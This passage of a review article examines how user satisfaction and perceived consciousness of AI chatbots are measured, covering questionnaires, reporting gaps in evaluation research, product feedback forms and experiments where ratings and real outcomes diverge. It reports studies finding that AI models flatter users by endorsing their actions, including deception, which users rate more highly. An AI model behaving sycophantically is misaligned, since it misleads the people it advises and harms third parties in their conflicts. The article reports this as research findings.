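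Comparisons between characters also can't show whether respondents thought the robot, Kismet, had any consciousness at all, only whether they thought it had more or less than a frog. Respondents had also read that Kismet "perceives a variety of natural social signals", which partly answered the question for them. *Mind Perception in HRI* used the same 18 capacities to compare a friendly robot with a neutral one. Its scoring assigned every capacity to one robot or the other, so a participant who thought neither could feel hungry still gave one of them a point for hunger.

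The Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck, Kulić and colleagues published in 2009, also comes from robotics. Like the UEQ, it uses pairs of opposite words, here on a scale from 1 to 5. HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) lists five pairs under anthropomorphism, which is how human the robot seems:

- fake / natural
- machinelike / humanlike
- unconscious / conscious
- artificial / lifelike
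- moving rigidly / moving elegantly

Suppose one user gives a chatbot 5, 4, 1, 4 and 3 on these pairs, and another gives it 3, 3, 5, 3 and 3. Both average 3.4, but the first user thinks the chatbot sounds natural and is not conscious, while the second is sure it is conscious. Anyone interested in consciousness needs to look at the third pair separately. The last pair makes little sense for a chatbot, which has no body. Stacchio and colleagues left out the whole anthropomorphism group because they considered it more relevant to robots.

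### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious?

In 2024, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming published a survey of 300 US residents. According to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, 67% saw some possibility that ChatGPT was conscious, and people who used such tools more often were more likely to think so. The researchers also said that non-experts do not understand consciousness the way a neuroscientist or psychologist would.

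*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a larger study of the same question, in which 410 US adults rated ChatGPT from 1 ("clearly does not have conscious experiences") to 100 ("clearly has conscious experiences"). About 43% chose 1. The other 57% count as seeing some possibility of consciousness, but the median rating was 6. A headline about that majority would give a very different impression from one about the median.

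An answer of 30 is also ambiguous. It could mean a 30% chance that ChatGPT is fully conscious, a belief that it is slightly conscious, or a polite "I don't know". The same people rated ChatGPT on 20 other mental states. They gave it an average of 59 for those related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and 12 for those related to experience, such as fear and happiness.

*AI and Consciousness* (2026) describes a growing public readiness to see current technology as conscious, but notes that people still attribute sentience to AI much less than to living things. In the two US surveys, by contrast, the share choosing "clearly does not" rose from 33% to 43% over 13 months. This rise is weak evidence of a change in opinion, because the samples were different and the second study added a task in which people took advice from ChatGPT.

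### What moves the answer

How a machine looks or talks can affect how people answer questions about its mind. In *Robots with Display Screens*, participants answered questions such as "How much is this robot capable of thinking?" on a scale from 1 to 7. They credited the robot with more mind when its screen showed a more humanlike face.

Wording can have a similar effect. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* cites evidence that people attribute more experience to a system when its text includes phrases like "I might be wrong", an emotional tone or references to its own past. A developer can add or remove all of these with an instruction to the model, so changing that instruction could raise the ratings.

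*AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey about dialogues with language models in which the same cue raised some people's ratings of consciousness and lowered other people's. Since they were judging the same kind of text, the difference must come largely from the raters.

Gray and colleagues also found some differences of this kind, such as Republicans attributing less agency to the robot than Democrats did. But the researchers made 234 comparisons between groups and found 23 significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 12, so any single difference is weak evidence.

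People can also say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it, as *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out. The paper distinguishes direct statements ("ChatGPT is conscious") from indirect ones ("it cares"). A user who says that the assistant "cares" may mean it no more literally than a driver who says that the car hates cold mornings.

When people judge a chatbot to be conscious, their judgment is therefore evidence about them and the cues they respond to. It is useful for studying public opinion or identifying which users may become attached to a chatbot, but it does not help settle whether the chatbot is conscious.

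### Feeling understood and being understood

Researchers can more easily check whether an assistant understood a request, because they can write down what the user needed and compare it with the answer. Zheng and colleagues set three fixed requirements for each task, and two researchers checked all 72 prepared paragraphs of advice against them. Every participant got one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. In the smart lock task, for example, the assistant could respect a user's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive when the user had only one week.

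Both groups therefore received equally faulty answers. Yet people who had answered the assistant's questions rated its understanding higher (5.4 on average, against 4.9 for the others) and accepted faulty answers unchanged more often (52% against 39%).

The higher rating was partly justified, because the assistant's advice followed the preferences these people had just given, while the other group got options that the researchers' software had picked at random. But the item covered "requirements and preferences" together, and the assistant handled the requirements no better. Separate items might have shown whether people noticed the difference.

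Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that answering the assistant's questions gave people the impression of mutual understanding they get in ordinary conversation, where people ask and answer questions until they seem to understand each other well enough to go on. Researchers call this process grounding. The other is that people liked seeing their own choices in the answer. The study can't separate the two, but a future one could by having the assistant ask the questions and then ignore the replies. Zheng and colleagues also cite research suggesting that whether people feel heard by an AI can depend on how the interaction is framed, as well as on what the answer contains.

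Another comparison comes from Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, who trained an assistant to offer help without being asked. They tested whether it could identify which kinds of preference mattered in a situation, such as timing or tone. They scored this from 0 to 1, with penalties for both missed and wrongly added categories. Separately, language models playing the users rated the quality of each interaction, including its timing and relevance. The same assistant got these scores with three different simulated users:

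| Model playing the user | Preferences identified | Interaction quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.730 | 0.923 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.449 | 0.946 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.707 | 0.619 |

The assistant got its best rating from the simulated user whose preferences it identified least well. This shows that, at least with simulated users, a high rating does not always mean the assistant identified the user's preferences well. The simulated users differed in how they expressed preferences as well as in how generously they rated.

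Felt performance can also fall while measured performance rises. The students studied by Avula and colleagues considered more factors in their decisions when Max made suggestions than when Max only asked clarifying questions, but they gave Max lower ratings for finding everything they needed. The researchers' explanation is that the suggestions made the students realize how much more there was to find out.

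Users' impressions are sometimes more reliable. Xuan and colleagues also had 34 real people interact ten times with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that never did, or one that alternated. People with the adaptive assistant rated it higher on perceived adaptation, and several people with the alternating one could tell which interactions had used their feedback. The evidence is thin, with about 11 people per group, but it makes sense that people judge an assistant's understanding better when they have told it what to change and can see whether it did.

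### When feeling understood is a good outcome

One reply is that feeling understood matters in itself. Someone who talks to a chatbot after a bad day may want to feel heard, and nobody is better placed to say whether they did. A researcher comparing two ways of responding to bad news can reasonably use that feeling as the main outcome, as long as the conclusion is only about the feeling. If the chatbot also gives medication advice, someone has to check that advice separately.

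People also defend these ratings by arguing that users who feel understood will trust the assistant, but the evidence is mixed. In the clarifying-question study, trust did not rise significantly with perceived understanding. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who saw ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were no more likely to follow its advice. People who saw it as more intelligent were more likely to follow it. More trust would not necessarily have been good for them, either. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right only about 62% of the time, and people's final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

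Perceived understanding is more plausible as a sign of continued use. Xuan and colleagues note that people ignore or switch off assistants that keep interrupting at bad moments, and participants who used their adaptive assistant gave higher ratings for comfort and willingness to use it again. But those participants gave their opinion at the end of a one-hour session. A company that wants to use perceived understanding to predict future use should check whether the people who felt understood used the assistant again.

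## What papers and products leave undocumented

To judge a satisfaction score, a reader needs to know the exact question, who answered it and which system they used. Research papers often leave out at least one of these, and companies tell their users even less about the feedback they collect.

### Missing questions in research papers

The most detailed count comes from natural language generation, the study of systems that write text such as summaries or conversational replies. In *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020) reviewed all 578 papers from two specialist conference series between 2000 and 2019. They found that 165 papers included human evaluations, mostly in which people judged a system's writing. These papers contained 478 evaluations, each of a single quality such as fluency or usefulness.

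In 311 of the 478 evaluations (65%), the paper did not give the question or prompt that the judges saw. In 279 (58%), it did not define the quality being rated, and in 98 (21%), it did not name that quality. Most papers did report the type and size of the scale, so a reader could learn that a system scored 4 out of 5 without learning what the judges were asked.

Readers can't tell what a paper measured from the name of the quality alone, because researchers use the same word for different things. Howcroft and colleagues counted 204 names for what they considered 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 meanings, some combining several qualities. "Usability" could mean clarity, the overall quality of the text, usefulness for a task, or user satisfaction. If a paper reports high usability without giving the question raters answered, readers can't tell whether users were satisfied.

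Printing the question also lets readers spot its faults. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 questions or prompts that covered two to four qualities at once, for example by asking how grammatical and readable a text was. People may weigh these qualities differently, which makes their answers hard to compare.

Nine of the researchers read the papers, taking 25 to 30 minutes for each one. They often disagreed about what a paper had measured. In a test on ten papers, where 0 meant chance agreement and 1 meant perfect agreement, even the five readers who agreed best with everyone else reached only 0.25 among themselves. The figure of 71 qualities is therefore rough. The count of missing questions should be more reliable, because checking whether a paper prints its question takes less judgement. Only ten of the 478 evaluations measured user satisfaction, so the review is mainly evidence about how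 researchers report human judgements in general.

*Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a smaller survey of 2020 papers on creative text generation, also found that most omitted the questions evaluators were asked, and that none of the researchers had tested their evaluation beforehand.

### What has improved since 2020

The largest recent review is *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026). They used language models to extract details from 14,171 papers published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, then analysed the 3,334 that dealt with the most common text-generation tasks. Human readers checked the method on 110 papers and agreed with the models 90% of the time on whether a paper had used human evaluation.

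The share of papers with a human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025. The share using an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score the text in place of a person, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46%. These figures track only which methods researchers chose, and not whether those who still asked people printed the question more often, so they can't be compared directly with the 65% that Howcroft and colleagues found.

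The clearest improvement is in reporting tools, which now include a standard form (described below), but researchers often don't use them. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) compared 66 recent papers with 29 points of good evaluation practice and found that the papers followed these practices 27% of the time on average.

Papers also leave out details that would be easy to give. Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, looked at how 2023 papers reported scores calculated by software, which can vary with the program used. At one conference, 66% of papers gave no details of the program, even in an appendix, and at another 57% gave none, although a link would have been enough.

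Researchers seldom report such gaps in their own work. *What Limits Us?* (2026) sorted the limitations that language researchers acknowledge in their papers. In its sample, 181 papers, about 1%, mentioned obstacles to repeating the work, such as missing documentation or incomplete code. Outside readers find omissions in a far larger share of papers, although the samples differ and authors may not notice what they have left out.

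### ChatGPT studies and recommender chatbots

The reviews so far mostly concern people judging texts. Seaborn's review of ChatGPT studies is closer to the subject of user satisfaction, because the participants had used the assistant themselves. In December 2024, Seaborn screened 272 reports and kept 58, which covered 64 studies and 15,759 participants. The 143 outcomes, nearly all of them self-reported, came with some large gaps:

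| Detail | Number that did not report it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Version of ChatGPT | 21 of 58 reports | 36% |
| Free or paid version | 55 of 58 reports | 95% |
| Whether people used voice mode | 51 of 58 reports | 88% |
| Whether anyone had validated the measure | 47 of 143 outcomes | 33% |
| Whether anyone had checked its reliability | 39 of 143 outcomes | 27% |

Satisfaction scores are hard to interpret when a study doesn't report the model version. Most of the studies that named a version had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which differed considerably in ability but were both called ChatGPT. If a study reports only that users were satisfied with "ChatGPT", readers can't tell from the scores which model those users rated.

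Researchers checked reliability for 56 of the 143 outcomes (39%). They did not check it for 48 and gave no information for the other 39. Validation was less common, covering 37 outcomes (26%). Researchers used new questions for about half of the outcomes, even though established questionnaires such as the SUS and the UEQ were available. Of the 17 reports that presented a new instrument, nine had not validated it.

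The word "satisfaction" could also refer to unexpected measures. One study in the review counted attempts to use ChatGPT, though another researcher might read a high count as a sign of frustration.

These figures probably understate the problem. Seaborn excluded preprints, pilot studies, and papers with too little detail about their methods, so the count leaves out the worst-documented work. Some error in the other direction is also possible, because Seaborn read all the papers alone and a second reader might have found a few details that Seaborn missed.

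*Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Mahmud, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in research on conversational recommenders, chatbots that help people choose things such as films, music or meals. It covered 23 studies from 2017 to 2025, selected from 356 records. Satisfaction was the most common measure, used in 18 studies, and 21 studies relied on self-reports. Thirteen studies cited validated questionnaires or frameworks, while the other ten used new questions or barely described where their questions came from.

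A familiar metric name can mislead when the details are missing. In one of the 23 studies, researchers reported a Net Promoter Score of 92% after 50 people tried a nutrition app. According to the review, the survey used a five-point scale, but the standard score needs answers from 0 to 10. A company that compared its own standard score with this 92% would be comparing two different calculations.

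Even careful reviewers can lose track of study designs. Mahmud and colleagues had at least two researchers check the details of every study, yet their paper describes one study of a music recommender as a three-week diary study in one place and as an experiment comparing separate groups in another. Readers who wanted to repeat that study would have to consult the original paper.

### Feedback forms in products

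Products have no methods section, so outsiders have to learn what they can from the feedback form. Frik and colleagues inspected 40 products with generative AI and found that eight had no feedback form. Many of the others used a general form for rating a service or reporting bugs, with only slight changes.

The web and mobile versions of the same product often had different feedback forms. Some products asked for both praise and complaints on the web but only complaints on a phone, and some had no way to give feedback on a phone. The answer options could also differ or appear in a different order.

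These differences can change a company's results even when the assistant stays the same. Suppose web users give 800 thumbs up and 200 thumbs down. The positivity rate (thumbs-up ratings divided by all thumbs ratings) is 80%. The company then releases a phone app that accepts only complaints, and it receives 200. The combined rate falls to 800 out of 1,200, or 67%. Anyone who saw only the two percentages would think the assistant had got worse.

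The eBay customers were more confused about what a thumb referred to when a feature returned both text and a list of products. Some thought the thumbs below covered only the products, some thought they also covered the text, and others thought they covered the whole feature. eBay's designers, engineers and other experts disagreed too. When thumbs were placed on top of an image, people were more likely to think they referred to that image, but some still read them differently.

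Some forms offered preset reasons for a bad rating, such as "being lazy" or "overactive refusal", that are familiar to people who build language models but unclear to most users. If a company later reports that few users complained about refusals, that may be because few recognised the term for what had annoyed them.

Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined gave no indication of what would happen to users' feedback. Users could not tell whether the company would use it to train the model for everyone or only to adjust their own recommendations, who would read it, or whether the rest of the conversation would be sent with it. Where a notice explained some of this, it often appeared only after the user had clicked thumbs up or down, and in some cases the form had already sent the vote by then. Links to further information usually led to general policies that rarely explained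 what happened to feedback.

Frik and colleagues looked for design faults but did not try to measure how common each was. They examined popular, free, English-language products, and six of the 32 feedback forms belonged to eBay, which collaborated on the research. Smaller companies may well do worse, since they have fewer designers and lawyers.

Documents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, cited by Frik and colleagues, describe feedback in general terms as a way to improve and monitor their systems. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code is more specific. It gives the survey question and says Anthropic does not train on the answers. OpenAI explained how it had used thumbs ratings in one GPT-4o update after the update went wrong.

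An outsider needs more than a general statement of purpose to interpret a satisfaction figure. A company that announces that 90% of ratings were positive would also need to publish the question and answer options, which users saw them and when, and what share of those users answered. If the web and phone app forms differed, it would need to publish these details for each.

### Why the details go missing

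The reviews only counted what was missing from papers and forms, so most of the proposed reasons for the omissions are inferences, some more convincing than others.

Some evidence supports lack of space as an explanation. Schmidtová and colleagues cite a 2023 survey by van Miltenburg and colleagues, in which researchers named page limits, a lack of tools and a lack of time or money as barriers to error analysis. But error analysis means sorting through a system's mistakes and can take weeks, while copying out a survey question takes a minute and adds one line. Page limits better explain missing screenshots and long instructions, though those could go in an appendix.

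A related explanation is that researchers gain little from careful reporting. Gehrmann and colleagues argue that there is a mismatch between doing high-quality evaluations and publishing new models. This is plausible, since a new model with a higher score makes a more exciting paper than a well-documented questionnaire. But they did not test the argument by comparing researchers who faced different incentives.

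There is good evidence that the field lacked an agreed standard. Researchers used 204 names for 71 qualities, and *Disentangling the properties of human evaluation methods* (Belz, Mille and Howcroft, 2020) concluded that it was generally unclear which evaluations could be compared. It is less certain that the lack of a standard caused the poor documentation, because a researcher can publish a question's wording without one. Established usability questionnaires also existed long before ChatGPT, and researchers still wrote new questions for about half of the outcomes in Seaborn's review.

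Researchers may leave words like "satisfaction" undefined because the meaning seems obvious to them. The 15 meanings of "fluency" show that they would be wrong to assume a shared meaning, but don't show that anyone made that assumption.

Changes to interfaces and models are a poor excuse for failing to record what was on the screen during a study, because a dated screenshot would do that. They do explain why other people struggle to repeat a study later. *What Limits Us?* quotes researchers who warn that their results with GPT-4 may be hard to reproduce if the service changes, and Frik and colleagues revised some of their own screens between test sessions.

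Commercial secrecy is also an inferred explanation, and it can account for only some of the omissions. Academic researchers who wrote their own questions had no trade secret to protect. A company can't keep its survey question secret, because every user who gets the survey can read it. Secrecy is a more plausible reason for omitting response rates and how the company chooses whom to survey, since competitors couldn't find those out themselves.

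### A standard form for reporting evaluations

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) is a form based on earlier recommendations that researchers can fill in for each experiment. Its five parts cover the paper, the system, the people and design, the qualities measured, and ethics. Many questions are multiple choice to make experiments easier to compare.

For each quality, up to a maximum of ten, researchers enter:

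- the name and definition they gave to the people judging it
- the number of possible answers, a list of them, and how they appeared on the screen
- the exact question or instruction
- how they turned the answers into a score
- how far the judges agreed, if they measured it.

Researchers filling in the form also report how they recruited and trained participants, and whether they paid them or already knew them. They include a screenshot or description of what participants saw, and describe any checks that led them to discard answers. A paper that reported all of this would have avoided every omission that Howcroft and colleagues counted.

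*Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) says that researchers can fill in most of the form before they begin. That could be more useful than filling it in afterwards, because writing down a definition of satisfaction may reveal that the team does not have one. The paper also offers a shorter list of 20 questions. It has a question about what people see during the evaluation, but it drops the separate request for the exact wording, the detail most often missing from the papers that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed.

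The first version of the datasheet also has gaps when researchers apply it to AI assistants. Its five questions about the system cover the type of input and output, the task and the languages, so a researcher could answer all five and still omit the system's version, which is missing from 36% of the ChatGPT reports. The datasheet has a question about how many people took part, but none about how many the researchers invited. If most of those invited did not answer, the ones who did may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

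### Attempts to repeat published evaluations

Missing details become a practical problem when someone tries to repeat a study. *ReproGen* (Belz, Agarwal and colleagues, December 2020) proposed a shared task in which several research teams would repeat human evaluations of generated text. In a larger project that followed, ReproHum, partner laboratories repeated many published evaluations. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a report on one of these repeats, describes poorly defined criteria and too little training for evaluators as common flaws in human evaluations. When both occur, scores could differ because of the texts or because each person understood the question differently.

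Teams repeating a study have sometimes needed help from the people who ran the original. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) reports repeating a human evaluation of software that detects translation errors, and it thanks two researchers for their assistance. Such help may not be available a few years later, when people have changed jobs or lost their files. In the title of a 2023 paper, Belz and colleagues list "missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws" as obstacles and call it impossible to assess whether earlier human evaluations can be reproduced.

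Satisfaction studies are harder to repeat than studies of written texts, where a second team can show the same texts to new readers. A user's satisfaction depends on a conversation the user helped write, so a new participant will have a different conversation, possibly with a different model under the same product name. Unless the first paper identifies the model, the second team can't tell whether a lower score came from the new users or a different model.

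### Rewriting a vague sentence

Many papers would describe a satisfaction measure with a sentence like "Users rated satisfaction from 1 to 5." Another team could not repeat the study from that description, because it omits whether people rated one answer, the conversation or the product, what the numbers meant, and who the users were. It also omits whether 5 was the best score, which readers can't assume because the two published versions of the chatbot scale by Borsci and colleagues run in opposite directions.

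Here is a fuller version, for an invented study of a travel assistant:

> Between 2 and 13 March 2026, the researchers emailed a random sample of 400 people who had used the assistant in February. Of these, 212 started the study and 197 finished it. Each person used the English web version, running model version 3.2 with memory switched off, to plan a weekend trip of their own choice. As soon as they ended the conversation, they saw a new page with the question: "How satisfied are you with the help you got in this conversation?" They had to choose one of five labelled buttons: 1 (very dissatisfied), 2 (dissatisfied), 3 (neither satisfied nor dissatisfied), 4 (satisfied) or 5 (very satisfied). The page did not define satisfaction, and the participants had no training. Everyone who finished received £5. Six people chose "very dissatisfied", 11 chose "dissatisfied", 24 chose "neither satisfied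 nor dissatisfied", 72 chose "satisfied" and 84 chose "very satisfied", which gives an average rating of 4.1. The researchers excluded no completed answers.

Most of this follows the datasheet, but the model version, the dates and the number of people invited go beyond its sections on the system and the participants. The words "in this conversation" avoid the kind of confusion that Frik and colleagues found with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The timing shows that nobody had yet taken the trip, so a traveller who had just planned to catch the Sunday ferry would still have chosen 5.

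Publishing the full set of answers also lets readers do their own calculations. Of the 197 people who finished, 156 (79%) chose 4 or 5. Those 156 are 39% of the 400 people invited, and the opinions of the 203 who did not finish are unknown. Someone who read only that "79% of users were satisfied" would not know that anyone had failed to finish.

The paper could add the invitation email, a screenshot of the rating page and, with the participants' permission, the conversations. Saved conversations would be especially useful if the company later withdrew the model, because new people could still read and rate them. These would be third-party ratings, though, and a difference from the original scores might only mean that readers and users had judged different things.

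## Experiments that compare ratings with results

Even a fully documented satisfaction score does not show whether users got good help. To find out, researchers have to measure what users achieved as well as how they rated the help. In several such experiments, ratings and results moved in opposite directions, and in a few they moved together. The relationship seems to depend largely on the task, because people can judge some results immediately and others only later, if at all.

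### Better essays and a lower rating

*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people write better with AI if they have to plan first. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, recruited 297 US knowledge workers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person wrote two business documents with a chatbot, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about launching hybrid work at a client company.

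In the first task, 153 people used an interface with planning panels. After they typed a request, one panel prompted them to specify who the reader was, what the document should achieve and how detailed it should be. A second panel showed suggestions for analysing the problem and organising the text. The AI wrote a draft only after these steps. The other 144 people used the same chatbot without the panels, and nobody had panels in the second task.

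The panels improved the first essay by 0.089 points on a scale from 1 to 4, after adjustment for differences between the groups such as how often people used AI. This is a small effect. Before adjustment, the groups differed by 0.29 standard deviations (Hedges' g). If the scores follow a bell curve, a random essay from the panel group would score higher than a random essay from the other group about 58% of the time.

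After the first task, participants answered the question "How helpful did you find the AI tool?" on a scale from 1 to 5. The panel group rated it 4.40 on average and the group without panels 4.77, an adjusted difference of −0.342. Both groups found the tool very helpful, and the average without panels was close to the top of the scale. The panel group also felt less in control (3.78 against 4.09).

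Another language model, GPT-5.4, scored the essays on seven qualities, such as the strength of the argument. In an early test, its scores depended partly on layout, and the panel group's essays had more headings, so the researchers removed the formatting before the final scoring. Pairs of people also rated a sample of the essays. Across 107 essays, the model's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings. In the first task, the panels' benefit was 0.44 points in the human ratings but only 0.07 in the model's scores for the same essays. The human raters had read the formatted versions, so the headings may have influenced them, although a clear layout is also part of a good business document.

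Three days later, the researchers asked participants what topic they had written about in each essay. Of those who answered, 65% of the panel group could name the topic of the first essay, compared with 46% of the other group. For the second essay, the figures were 54% and 38%. The researchers scored answers leniently, giving credit to people who mixed up the two essays.

Only 159 people, about half of those invited, completed this follow-up. The two groups returned at almost the same rate, but people who wrote better first essays were more likely to come back. The estimates are also very imprecise. For the first essay, the panels multiplied the odds of remembering the topic by about 5, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 21.

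Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, so readers can't check which comparisons they had planned. This matters most for the recall results, which only just reached statistical significance. The statistical evidence for a difference in helpfulness was much stronger (p < 0.001).

### Were the users wrong?

The helpfulness ratings may reflect the extra time and stress that came with the panels, rather than a failure to recognise good help. The first task took 27.8 minutes on average with the panels and 16.4 minutes without them. On scales from 1 to 10, the panel group felt more rushed (5.2 against 4.2) and more frustrated or stressed (3.6 against 2.6). The question about helpfulness did not exclude these effects, so someone who worked 11 minutes longer to gain 0.09 points could reasonably call the tool less helpful.

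Walker and colleagues built the same idea into PARADISE, which adds points for success and subtracts them for effort, whereas the essay score does not account for effort. Kewenig and colleagues checked whether the extra time explained the better essays and found that it did not. This makes it more likely that the panels themselves helped, but participants still had to spend the extra time.

Whether the extra time was worth it depends on the document and on whose scores are right. The 0.44-point gain that the human raters saw might justify 11 more minutes on a proposal to an important client, but it would not justify them on a routine memo.

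The ratings also could not reflect benefits that appeared in the second task, because users rated the tool's helpfulness before starting it. In that task, people who had used the panels earlier wrote slightly better essays (by 0.070 points) in about the same time as everyone else. Their instructions to the AI were also clearer and better structured, scoring 14.4 out of 39 against 11.1.

The panel group may also have underrated their own work. The researchers asked people how successful they had been, but published the answer only as part of an overall workload score, which averages five answers and counts feeling less successful as a higher load. The panel group's total across the five was about 3.7 points higher. The four answers published separately account for about 2.9 of those points, which suggests that the panel group felt roughly 0.8 points less successful on a scale from 1 to 10.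 This is a rough estimate from published averages, but it suggests that some of the drop in helpfulness ratings came from people misjudging their results, as well as from the extra effort.

A future study could distinguish between these explanations by asking people to rate the essay, the effort and the tool separately. It could also let each person try both interfaces. Participants in this study used only one, so they could not compare essays they had written with each.

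### Believing that AI saves time

People can also misjudge how much effort an assistant saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on this at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In it, 16 software developers worked on 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

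Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so even the low end was a slowdown rather than the saving the developers believed they had made. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

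The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had worked on each task. The study therefore compares many reports on individual tasks with one overall impression at the end. The task reports are probably more accurate, because they describe recent work and do not require developers to imagine how long it would have taken without AI. Developers did each task only once, so they could not observe that difference directly.

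Satisfaction and time saved are different things. A developer might accurately report high satisfaction with a slower tool because it makes the work less tiring, so a company that takes satisfied developers as evidence of faster work could be wrong.

The slowdown applied to early-2025 tools and to experts working on large, demanding projects. In a February update, METR (2026) reported a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the original study. When AI was allowed, tasks took those ten developers 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

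METR considers these figures unreliable and believes the true speedup was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably also put people off. Some participants ran AI agents in the background while working on something else, and struggled to say how long any one task had taken.

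Developers may still have some idea of where AI helps most, even if they misjudge by how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. This is only weak evidence, because the problems with METR's data also affect the reanalysis.

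In May, METR (2026) published a survey about how AI affects the value of people's work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to multiply it by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed. A first look at some respondents' public work suggested that the highest estimates were exaggerated. However, AI could add a lot of value without making people faster, for example by helping them take on projects they would otherwise have skipped.

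### Higher ratings for worse help

A user may also like an assistant for a quality that makes its help worse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied advice about personal conflicts. They compared 11 AI models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating somebody.

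"Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence" reports two preregistered experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated the responses as higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

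The experimenters chose which kind of response people got, so the difference between the groups can't be explained by the fact that some people may have been in the right and had little to apologise for. The result is limited to people's willingness to repair a conflict, and people don't always do what they intend. The other person in the conflict also has an interest in the advice but never gets to rate it.

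In their study of clarifying questions, Zheng and colleagues tested mistakes that users could find themselves. Participants who first answered the assistant's questions felt better understood and were more satisfied overall (5.3 against 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7). They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the other group, and felt less need to double-check.

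Like their feeling of being understood, their higher satisfaction was partly deserved. They asked for a change based on personal taste after only 11% of answers, compared with 19% in the other group. They also accepted more answers unchanged, whether correct or faulty:

| | Accepted correct answers | Accepted faulty answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant asked questions first | 76% | 52% | 24 points |
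| Assistant answered directly | 61% | 39% | 22 points |

The questions therefore seem to have made people more likely to accept answers in general, without making them much worse at telling good answers from bad ones. Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted an answer with a mistake on a topic the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a topic as settled once they have discussed it.

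Participants rated their satisfaction before the researchers explained the mistakes. A second rating after the explanation would have shown how much of that satisfaction depended on not noticing the mistakes.

Specialist tasks make mistakes even harder to notice. In *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) asked programmers to use GitHub Copilot to check whether medical records software met requirements based on HIPAA, a US health privacy law. Copilot had to say how well the software met each requirement, explain why and identify the relevant code. Programmers rated how far they agreed with each part of its response on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 meant "agree". Two experts had already worked out the answers.

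| Part of the answer | Average agreement (out of 4) | Match with the experts (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| How well the software met the requirement | 3.27 | 0.381 |
| Explanation | 3.31 | 0.520 |
| Location of the code | 3.34 | 0.203 |

The programmers agreed with the assistant more than 90% of the time. In one case, the requirement was about creating passwords, but the assistant pointed to code for resetting them, and the programmer strongly agreed. The mistake is easy to miss because the two tasks sound similar.

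The match scores may not be fully reliable. The score for explanations measures similarity to the experts' text, so a correct explanation in different words could lose points. The code location score is an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the identified code was relevant) with recall (how much of the relevant code the assistant found). F1 should lie between the two, but the published precision and recall are 0.151 and 0.142, both lower than the F1 score of 0.203. Still, all of these figures are low, so the assistant clearly did much worse than its users thought.

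Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also used PARADISE to study what predicted satisfaction. Users were happier with shorter responses and with an assistant that took the initiative. Task success was not in the final equation, and the researchers took this to mean that being right did not predict satisfaction.

This part of the study is much weaker. The researchers started with 21 possible predictors and only 32 conversations, so they could easily have missed a real effect. Task success was the last predictor they removed. It is also unclear what they measured as task success, because the published values go up to 1.80 and the kappa score that PARADISE uses for success can't exceed 1. The ratings of individual answers are better evidence that users missed mistakes.

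### Where ratings and results agree

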